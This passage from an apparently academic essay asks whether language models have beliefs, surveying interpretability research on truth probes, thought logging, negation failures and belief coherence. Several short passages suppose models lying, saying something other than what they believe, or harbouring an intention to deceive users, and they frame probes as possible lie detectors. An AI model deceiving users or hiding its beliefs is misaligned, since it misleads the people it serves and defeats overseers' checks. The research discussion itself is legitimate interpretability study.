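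David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that gives the interpreter much more evidence. His imagined interpreter knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including his brain. From these facts the interpreter has to "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and what he means by his words. Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a brain.

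Chalmers points out that researchers do know nearly that much about a neural network. They can record every weight and activation, run the same input again, and change a single number to see what happens. The corresponding task, which he calls computational interpretation, is to work out a network's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment.

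Karl's interpreter could have a complete description of his brain and still not know which state is the belief that it is raining. She also needs a theory of what gives a state its content.

### Information and use

Most theories of representation appeal to information, to use, or to both. According to information theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Some cells in the visual system represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such an edge is in view. According to use theories, what a state represents depends on what it goes on to do. If amplifying a pattern of activation makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Chalmers thinks that information theories work well for perception, while use theories work better for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy.

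Correlating with a fact is not enough to make an internal state a belief about that fact. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. Yet probes, which are classifiers trained on the network's activations, could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why this doesn't show that the network represents the board. The moves so far determine where the discs are. If the activations merely stored the moves, and the probe had learned the rules of Othello during its own training, the probe could be working out the position itself.

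Li's team therefore altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence, because it shows that the state both carries information and affects what the network does.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a language model in which one combination of activations differs between sentences about men and sentences about women, while another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A researcher can train a mathematical map that joins the two. Copying the joined quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes a plural verb more likely, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs, which no competent model of English has. The effect occurs because the map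 joins two combinations that the model keeps separate.

The same thing can happen with a more plausible hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues found a quantity in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that looked like the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. Copying its value from a sum that needs no carrying could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But when they deleted the part of the activations that contained this quantity, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

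Deletion tests have a weakness too, because they can miss a mechanism that the network uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a network may have two mechanisms that are each enough to produce an answer. Removing either one then changes nothing, even if both were at work. The small drop in accuracy is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't carry the one in this way. To apply a theory of content, we need to know how the network uses a state when nobody is interfering with it, and experiments can only give indirect evidence of that.

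### A log of thoughts

Chalmers proposes a goal for this research that he calls thought logging. A second system would take in the computational facts about an AI and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

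A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to active judgements or the most important attitudes. He would also like it to record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

Existing methods fall short of this. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition that a researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many more specific features, can find features nobody was looking for, but these mostly represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to whole propositions. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country, so that the probes together could recover "Greg lives in Italy".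 Models that reason in writing produce sentences that need no decoding, but these are often inaccurate about what led to the answer.

A list of sentences also suits some states better than others. Chalmers speaks of *generalized* propositional attitudes so that a log can include states such as a mouse's map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong although it isn't built like a sentence. He also sees it as an advantage that the term doesn't imply a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70.

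This doesn't refute the claim that only propositions stand in logical relations. Anyone who takes propositions to be structures of concepts will say that Chalmers has simply extended the word "proposition" to cover something else. The mouse's map, like the map of the cup and the key, can conflict with a sentence because it has accuracy conditions, whatever we call it. In a footnote, Chalmers also considers counting attitudes to things that are not propositions at all, such as worship of an object, as generalized propositional attitudes, though he grants that this is "perhaps a stretch". Classifying worship of a statue this way wouldn't make it contradict any belief.

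### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, respond to Chalmers in a way that bears more directly on support. They treat individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, as reasons for and against propositions. In their simplest example, a network classifies handwritten digits. They take 1,024 images with their correct labels and treat each pair as a possible world. A neuron's activations on these images form a list of 1,024 numbers, one for each world. To update on the list, one multiplies the probability of each world by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its number, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition *A* is

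½ × log(new odds on *A* / old odds on *A*)

where the logarithm is the natural one. A neuron that supports "The image shows a 3" with strength 2.36 therefore multiplies the odds on that proposition by about 112. By the same measure, the glimpse that multiplied the odds on a green tablecloth by 3.5 had a strength of about 0.63.

This closely resembles Hartry Field's proposal about experience, since in both cases the evidence consists of multipliers rather than a proposition that becomes certain. Even on the possible-worlds account, a list of multipliers isn't a proposition, because it gives each world a weight instead of dividing the worlds into those included and those excluded. So here something non-propositional supports a proposition in an exact sense, without a broader definition of "proposition".

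The list can't contradict anything, though. Since *e* raised to any power is greater than zero, updating never reduces the probability of a world to zero, so a neuron can count heavily against a proposition but can't rule it out. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a more logical reading, on which a neuron represents the proposition true in just the worlds where its activation is positive. That proposition can contradict others. But the two readings can give different results. If we added 10 to all of a neuron's activations, the rescaling would cancel the change and the neuron would support everything as strongly as before, yet on the logical reading it might now represent a proposition that is true in every world.

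An inferentialist can also reply that the list summarizes how the neuron responds to a thousand images, while on any one image the neuron has a single activation. Perhaps what supports "The image shows a 3" is just the proposition that the neuron responds in this way, much as the proposition that there is smoke supports the proposition that there is fire. Hornischer and Leitgeb have evidence that the network relies on these neurons. For every digit except 1, altering the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the digit always stopped the network from recognizing it. Getting the network to classify an image as a particular wrong digit was harder, and for most digits worked about 60% of the time. But a part of a system can make an answer more likely without being a belief or a reason that the system has.

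### Four tests for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else a language model would need to have beliefs. They look for something inside the model that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses when it produces text. Some critics think this is hopeless because language models only predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for having true beliefs, but keeping track of the truth was one way to leave descendants.

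They propose four criteria, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If they were usually wrong, we could not explain the model's success by saying that it has true beliefs. Researchers can test this only on claims whose truth is settled, and the true ones also tend to have other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would get the same score, but it would go wrong on disputed questions, which are the ones we would most like to ask about.

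The accuracy criterion descends from Davidson's principle of charity. In Lewis's version, we should credit the person we are interpreting with the mistakes we would have made given the same evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that Lewis's version may be better philosophically, because someone who controlled a model's training data could fill it with falsehoods, much as Descartes's demon deceives its victims. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test. That seems sensible as a method, but it means that accuracy is evidence of belief and not part of what belief is, since the demon's victims still have many beliefs.

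*Coherence* requires the marks to be roughly consistent, to stay the same when someone rewords a claim, and to extend to combinations of claims. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model's credences in the two should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough for belief, though. The property of being true in a possible world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome also obeys the laws of logic, and a model could represent that property, perhaps while writing a story, without believing that the tower is in Rome.

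*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, whether the claims are about cities, numbers or job applicants. If it does, researchers can develop a probe on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they can't. Again, states other than beliefs could meet this requirement. For example, a marker of whether a sentence sounds familiar might be decodable in the same way for every subject.

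Of the four, uniformity looks least like a condition on having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a network that tracked the truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of truth. We wouldn't deny that a woman has beliefs about faces and about arithmetic just because her brain stores them differently.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the marks, in a way appropriate to belief, when it decides what to write. The qualification "in a way appropriate to belief" is needed to exclude other information the model relies on, such as whether a noun is plural, but it makes the criterion hard to test. If researchers change a noun from plural to singular inside the model, they know that "is" should replace "are". They can't make a similar prediction about a change of belief, because its effects depend on the model's goal. True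 beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them.

Together the criteria exclude most of these impostors. The world with the Eiffel Tower in Rome fails accuracy, at least if enough else in it is different, and familiarity fails coherence, since a sentence and its negation can both sound familiar. A marker for what educated people generally accept is harder to exclude, because it could be accurate, nearly coherent, uniform, and useful for predicting what people write. (The probes that researchers have actually trained have often stumbled at an earlier point, over the word "not".)

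### What coherence takes for granted

We can check whether a state treats a content and its negation consistently only if the content has a negation. Theories of rational credence usually assume that credences cover an algebra of propositions, a collection that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this assumption and call it richness. A method that measures a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work for the conjunction of the two.

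This demand is reasonable for a language model, because researchers can give it the sentence "Paris is not in France" and examine the resulting activations. It is less reasonable for the Othello network, which has never received a sentence. If its activations do represent the board, they represent each square as black, white or empty, and this can conflict with a claim that a certain square is empty. But no obvious state represents that one of two squares is black without representing which one. A researcher could calculate a probability for this from the probe's outputs, but the researcher, not the network, would then be combining the two possibilities.

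Like Heck's mental map of Boston, the board state has no negation. It could be accurate, and the network could use it constantly, but it could still fail the coherence test without being inconsistent, because it lacks the contents that the test is about. This seems to show that the test is designed for beliefs that sentences express, rather than that the network has no beliefs about the board. Davidson might well have drawn the second conclusion, since he thought that a state could be a belief only as part of a largely coherent system of beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein offer their criteria only for language models, and they suggest in a footnote that researchers might study how a model itself represents possibilities, without going through sentences. A test of that kind might cover maps.

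### Would there be only one correct log?

Suppose a program carries an umbrella whenever the disutility of carrying it is less than the expected loss from going without, which is the program's credence in rain multiplied by the disutility of getting wet. The expected loss is 2 if the credence is 0.5 and the disutility of getting wet is 4, but it is also 2 if the credence is 0.25 and the disutility is 8. The program's umbrella choices therefore can't show which pair of values is right. Offering it bets on rain might help, but only if we can assume that the prize is worth the same to it in rain as in sunshine.

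W. V. Quine and Davidson both thought that this sort of problem is fundamental. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, raises it as an objection to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit everything about a system equally well, even if we assume that the system is ideally rational. There would then be no unique list to recover, and the contents of the log would depend partly on choices the interpreter had made in advance. The abstract concludes that we must either find strict constraints that single out one interpretation or give up interpretivism, the view that to have an attitude is to be best interpreted as having it.

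Two results suggest that looking inside the network isn't enough, even though it gives Lewis's interpreter much more to go on than Davidson's. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly, even when tested by intervening on its internal states, and that a single algorithm could fit several parts of the network.

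Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network implements any algorithm if the translation between activations and algorithm can be as complicated as we like. They even found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and untrained networks. An interpreter with enough freedom can find a belief in any network, so she needs to assume some limit in advance on how networks encode information. The usual choice is to allow only simple, linear translations, but the false "carry the one" shows that spurious features can survive this restriction too.

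In a blog post about the psychology of language models, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder accepts that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. He argues that belief becomes a useful notion only when we measure systems against a standard of what a rational agent in their position ought to believe. People don't fully meet such a standard either, but we can derive definite predictions from it. For example, a belief should sum up all the information an agent has, so once we know the belief, also knowing the truth shouldn't help us predict what the agent will do. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to this on simple decision problems. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) similarly tried to predict a model's answers to new prompts from a single degree of belief inferred from its other answers. They concluded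 that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs.

This shows that talk of belief can be more than an arbitrary redescription, but not that only one set of beliefs is acceptable. Whether that matters depends on how the alternatives differ. Davidson compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Nobody would need to choose between two logs that differed only in that way, but the difference would matter if one log contained an intention to deceive the user and the other did not. And if two equally good interpretations differed on whether a pattern of activation means that the tower is in Paris, there would be no fact about whether the pattern contradicts my belief that the tower is in Rome.

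### Other ways to explain a machine

Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire belong to a crude folk theory that science should replace. This may be more plausible for AI systems than for people, because AI systems are so different from the creatures the theory was made for. Even the Othello network may be less tidy than it first seemed, since some researchers think it computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules of thumb.

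Chalmers expects something like goals and models of the world to survive, even if belief and desire don't. He grants that one could in principle predict everything a network does from its algorithm alone. But such an explanation would be very hard for people to follow, miss general patterns, and leave out *why* the system did what it did. He adds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if they aren't among its basic working parts.

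That last point is right, but it makes the search for beliefs *inside* a network harder to justify. Daniel Dennett and other interpretivists think that a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. The system as a whole could then believe that the tower is in Paris even if no pattern of activation is that belief. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor think instead that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

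### Does belief need a mind?

People who think that belief requires consciousness, understanding or free will may say that none of this is about belief. Chalmers avoids the argument by talking about generalized attitudes, which thermostats can have. His approach is reasonable for engineers who want to predict a system, but it leaves open whether the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

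Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation and argue that language models meet them. Models have internal states that carry information and affect what they write, and they seem to reason with these states in some familiar ways. Some of these states also mirror the structure of what they represent. When GPT-3, which was trained only on text, was given grids labelled with northerly and easterly directions, it could label southerly and westerly ones correctly. Other theories require a history of selection, like the one that gave toads cells for detecting flies. Goldstein and Levinstein think training counts as such a history, because it keeps the weights that reduce errors.

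They also discuss the worry that a model that has only ever received text has no contact with cats. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model. Representation also doesn't always require a direct causal link. A low barometer reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. They acknowledge that some results are negative and that even a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to a slight degree. Overall, they make a good case, at least for the claim that models represent *something*.

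To be a belief, a state must do more than represent something, since nearly every theory also connects belief with action. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to believe that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if *p*, and one's other beliefs, were true. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought models showed too little behaviour to judge whether they had such dispositions. Coding agents have since provided more behaviour to judge by. They break a task into parts, write programs, test them, and try something else when a plan fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code and what they are trying to achieve.

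Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave the question of action open, because an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it often begins each session with no memory of the last one, and its training may have left it with a patchwork of tendencies and no unified set of aims. I find the point about instructions weak, since most employees get their goals at work in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein take instability most seriously. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and we don't expect a settled belief to change so easily.

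They suggest two replies. The model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers may shift only because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could be true, but without evidence from inside the model it is too convenient, because any inconsistency could be explained as lying. Alternatively, each conversation may produce a different agent with its own beliefs.

Wilder raises the same issue when he asks whether the believer is the trained network, the network with a particular set of instructions, or the network with a whole conversation behind it. Suppose one network answers "yes" in the role of a cautious doctor and "no" in the role of a salesman. If these are two agents, they disagree as two people might, and neither has to be irrational. If there is only one believer, it contradicts itself or is lying in at least one role. Deciding how many believers there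 are in one set of weights is similar to the problem Crane and Mellor faced in deciding how many experiences a person has when looking at rocks beside a waterfall.

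## Do the beliefs that probes read from language models obey logic?

If a network answers the same question "yes" when playing a doctor and "no" when playing a salesman, its answers don't show whether it contradicts itself or is lying in one of the roles. A probe might help, because it reads the network's activations instead of its answers. But if the readings are beliefs, they should be roughly consistent with each other, as beliefs are. A probe should not rate both a claim and its negation as true, or rate "A and B" as more probable than A. Early probes failed the negation test. Later ones do better, but it is often hard to tell whether the consistency comes from the network, from the sentences researchers give it, or from the way they built the probe.

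### Training a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, fill in the details of the usual procedure.

1. Researchers collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", and label them 1 for true or 0 for false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activation at its last word, in a fairly late layer. These models pass information only forwards, so the activation at "The" in "The earth is round" cannot reflect the rest of the sentence, but the activation at "round" can.
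3. The probe computes a number between 0 and 1 from the activation alone, and they adjust it to bring this number closer to the label.
4. They test the probe on statements about a subject that was not in its training data.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with 6,084 statements on six subjects, training on five and testing on the sixth. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, the probes' accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capital cities. (The capitals overlapped with the statements about cities in the training data, which helped.)

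Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built an even simpler probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement scores as more true the further its activation lies along that direction. Researchers can also shift an activation along this direction to see whether the model's output changes.

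### Truth without labels

A probe trained on labels also learns the labellers' mistakes, and nobody can label a claim whose truth is unknown. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for truth without labels, using only the logical fact that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values.

Their method starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model processes both. One obvious difference between the two activations is just that one text ends in "Yes", so Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe that gives each text a number. If *p* is the reading for "Yes" and *q* the reading for "No", the probe's penalty has two parts:

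consistency penalty = (*p* + *q* − 1)²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first part penalizes readings that don't add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe give 0.5 to everything, which the second part discourages.

| Reading for "Yes" | Reading for "No" | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
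| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 would be coherent credences, but the probe scores better by replacing them with 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the method can show at most which claims a model believes, not how strongly it believes them.

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for "yes" or "no", averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When prompts to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, began with several questions answered wrongly, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This is what one would expect if the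 misleading prompt changed the model's output without changing the answer it had computed internally.

The method sorts claims into two groups but cannot determine which group is true. A probe that gives high readings to all the falsehoods and low readings to all the truths gets the same penalty as one that does the opposite, because negation treats truth and falsity symmetrically. Burns and colleagues got around this by scoring each probe both ways and keeping the better score, so no probe could score below 50%. They also point out that conjunctions could, in principle, show which group is true. If we join one claim from each group with "and", the result is false, so the group it falls into must be the false one.

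### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first used probes trained on labeled statements about other subjects, which had been right about 81–83% of the time on ordinary scientific facts. On the negated facts, the same kind of probe was right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, since it would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original. So the probes seem to have responded slightly to "not", but far too weakly to judge negated statements reliably.

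Adding negated examples to the training data helped less than one might expect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original subjects, including the facts themselves, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not reliably in others.

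The method of Burns and colleagues did no better on the same model with pairs of plain sentences and their negations. The probes achieved very low penalties, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In one layer, the average reading was 0.990 for sentences without "not" and 0.012 for sentences with it, so the readings obeyed the rule for negation almost perfectly. But those probes had learned which sentence in each pair was negated, not which was true. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this, but some trace of the grammar evidently survived.

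Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better engineering would not solve the underlying problem, because many properties other than truth satisfy the same conditions. One of their examples is being both true and commonly believed. The probability that a claim is both and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed must add up to 1.

This is correct, but the example is less natural than it looks. A probe applies the same formula to both sentences in a pair. If it detected "true and commonly believed", an obscure truth and its negation would both get a reading of 0, and the consistency penalty would be 1. To avoid this, the probe would have to detect one property in affirmative sentences and a different one in negated sentences. They also mention a better example, which is being believed by most people. Where most people have an opinion, they usually believe either the claim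 or its negation, but not both.

Stricter tests of coherence might exclude majority opinion, but they can't exclude the opinions of one consistent person or what would be true in a world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Herrmann and Levinstein fully expect many structures in a model to be approximately coherent, even over a wider range of sentences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness. After the difference between the "Yes" and "No" templates is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the activations may still be something other than knowledge.

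These results are out of date. The models were weak by present standards, and researchers have since found that truth probes trained on simple statements can also work on negations and other logical combinations, at least in more capable models. But the argument about other properties doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### Beliefs in attention heads

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether models have anything like beliefs. It applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity to decoder-only models, which predict each word from the words before it, as most chatbots do.

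Their probes were linear, so each computed a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probes read activations from the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and from single attention heads, which are small components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They also used controls. A common control is to train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels, since a probe that can learn those too may only be memorizing its examples.

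On *accuracy*, large models did well, with activations that clearly distinguished true statements from false ones.

On *use*, pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did next. This is evidence that the direction can affect the model's behavior and isn't just a pattern the probe detects. But, as with the edits to what models say about the Eiffel Tower, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

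*Coherence*, measured with calibrated probes and by using probes on different datasets, was only moderate across models. Calibration adjusts a probe so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. This makes the readings easier to treat as probabilities, which the method of Burns and colleagues did not allow.

Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked consistently across subjects, which is evidence of *uniformity*. I think this casts some doubt on the most pessimistic reading of the earlier failures. A probe trained on a narrow set of sentences may pick up a shortcut even if the network has a general marker of truth, just as a program trained only on pictures of cows on grass may fail to recognize a cow on sand. If varied data removes the problem, the earlier failures were partly due to how the probes were trained.

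Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays a few of the basic roles of a belief. But if several heads carry separate readings of the same claim, those readings may conflict, and we would then need a way to decide which one is the model's belief. Moderate coherence will also be less convincing to someone who, like Davidson, requires beliefs to belong to a largely coherent system.

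It is unclear how coherent a probe's readings should be. If the readings for A and B are 0.9 and 0.8, the laws of probability require the reading for "A and B" to be between 0.7 and 0.8, the reading for "A or B" to be between 0.9 and 1, and these two readings to add up to 1.7. People often break such rules. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most subjects thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, but we don't conclude that they had no beliefs about Linda.

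### "Given that"

A belief system should also reflect support between claims, so that learning one claim changes the credences in others by the right amount. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for something like this in 12 models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. They trained probes to sort statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words into true, false and neither. The last were statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then trained probes on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", which they labelled true if both parts are true, false if *x* is true and *P* is false, and neither if *x* is false.

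This scheme puts four logical limits on the readings. For example, "Given *x*, *P*" can be true only if *P* is true, so its reading for "true" should never be higher than *P*'s. In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all four limits exactly.

Most of the violations were small. Dies and colleagues calculated how far they would have to adjust the readings to make them coherent. The typical adjustment was 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words. The size of the violations is much more informative than their number, because an estimate that breaks an exact limit by only a thousandth still counts as a violation.

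Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a model's belief holds up when the model is given other claims. A model might give the same reading to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" fairly plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile. Dies and colleagues define the *stability* of a belief *P* by taking the other claims *x* that the model doesn't reject and calculating the proportion for which "Given *x*, *P*" still has a reading above a threshold. A typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

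One experiment tested whether stability affects behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar readings but different stability, and having a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was statistically significant in only 11 of those 30, and in one other combination the more stable beliefs clearly moved more. Stability is therefore probably of some use in predicting how a model will behave, but not of much use for any particular belief.

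Their measure is a sensible way to test whether a belief survives, but it doesn't capture support as we defined it earlier. Let *P* be that a die landed on six, and *x* that it landed on an even number. "Given *x*, *P*" is true with probability 1/6, false with probability 1/3, and neither with probability 1/2. The ordinary conditional probability compares only the first two, which gives the 1/3 we found earlier. Dies and colleagues instead use the 1/6, which is also the probability of a six without *x*. As long as their readings are coherent, no claim can *raise* the reading of another. They also tried an estimate that divides as ordinary conditional probability does, which ranked beliefs similarly but gave nearly all of them a stability close to 1.

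### Confidence in two-step questions

Other researchers test the confidence a model expresses in its answers instead of probing its activations. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) present a set of tests called CoherenceBench. They measured confidence in three ways: asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct, comparing the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False" when checking the answer, and sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed.

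One test adds up a model's confidence in each of the different answers it gives to the same question. At most one answer is correct, so the total should not exceed 1. When the model was asked to state its confidence in each answer separately, it was nearly certain of each one, so the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Confidence can also be measured as the share of 16 answers that agree, but those shares must add up to 1, so we learn nothing about the model when it passes the test this way.

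Another test uses two-step questions. To say in which country the author of *Don Quixote* was born, a model has to identify Miguel de Cervantes and then say where he was born. Matta and colleagues argue that a model should be at least as confident when it is given the first step. They mainly studied a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. When they measured its confidence by the agreement among its answers, it was less confident with the first step supplied on 31% of the questions. Its stated confidence fell on only 4.9%, but only because it was nearly always close to 1 and had little room to fall.

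I doubt that all of the 31% are failures of logic. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that Cervantes and Lope de Vega wrote *Don Quixote*. She is certain that Lope de Vega was born in Spain, but only 70% confident that Cervantes was. Her confidence that the author was born in Spain should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and it should fall to 0.7 when she learns that the author was Cervantes. Her beliefs are coherent, but she fails the test. The rule holds only if getting the final answer right requires getting the first step right, and counting matching final answers doesn't check this.

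Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that when confidence measured by agreement is incoherent, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the spread of its answers doesn't reflect its beliefs. They suggest that one can attribute the incoherence to the beliefs if the measure passes a separate test of reliability, such as giving the same result when someone rewords the question. But rewording a question changed this measure by 0.163 on average, so it is too early to attribute the failures to the model itself, as they do. Their conclusion that well-calibrated confidence can still be incoherent is more secure. A system that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same number to a claim and to its negation.

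### When the conversation goes on

So far the tests have mostly compared separate sentences. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a truth probe's reading for a sentence can also depend on the sentences before it, and looked for the places in a model where related sentences have this effect.

This could be what we want from a belief, since beliefs should change with new evidence. But the probe might be detecting what is true *according to the text*. The logical consistency of its readings would then reflect the text, which might be a story, rather than the model's beliefs.

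In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) studied consistency over a growing conversation without also testing what the model knows. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct, so all that matters is whether the model sticks to its choice. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased the number of failures of logic, so a model can stick to its earlier choices and still reason badly from them.

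*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that even when a model gives the same answer every time, mild interference from the surrounding text can change that answer. Answers were more stable when the model also answered related questions well. This is consistent with Dies and colleagues' claim that related beliefs help keep a belief stable, although the evidence here comes from the model's answers rather than its activations.

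### When the model gives the wrong answer about Greg

Truth probes give a number to a sentence the researcher supplies. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead uses probes that extract propositions about the model's input. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", these probes should recover who has which job.

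The activations would contain the same four concepts, *Greg*, *Laura*, *nurse* and *physicist*, if the jobs were swapped, so finding those concepts doesn't show who has which job. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier suggested that the model links names to jobs with a kind of tag. The activation for a name is roughly the sum of one list of numbers for the name and another for its tag, and the activation for the matching job carries a corresponding tag. To find the part of the activations that holds these tags, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the tags, so that the model's answers about who did what would be no better than chance. They then looked for small changes that made it answer correctly again.

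Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. Swapping this part of the activations between two names made the model answer as if the two people had exchanged countries, while its other answers stayed correct. This is good evidence that the model itself uses the tags.

The full method matches each country, job or food that the probes find to the name whose tag fits best. Feng and colleagues trained it on simple sentences about two people and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Its score was the number of propositions that its list shared with the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in at least one of the two. It scored 0.99 on simple sentences, 0.90 on stories and 0.78 in Spanish. Asking the model directly gave scores of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78, in the same order.

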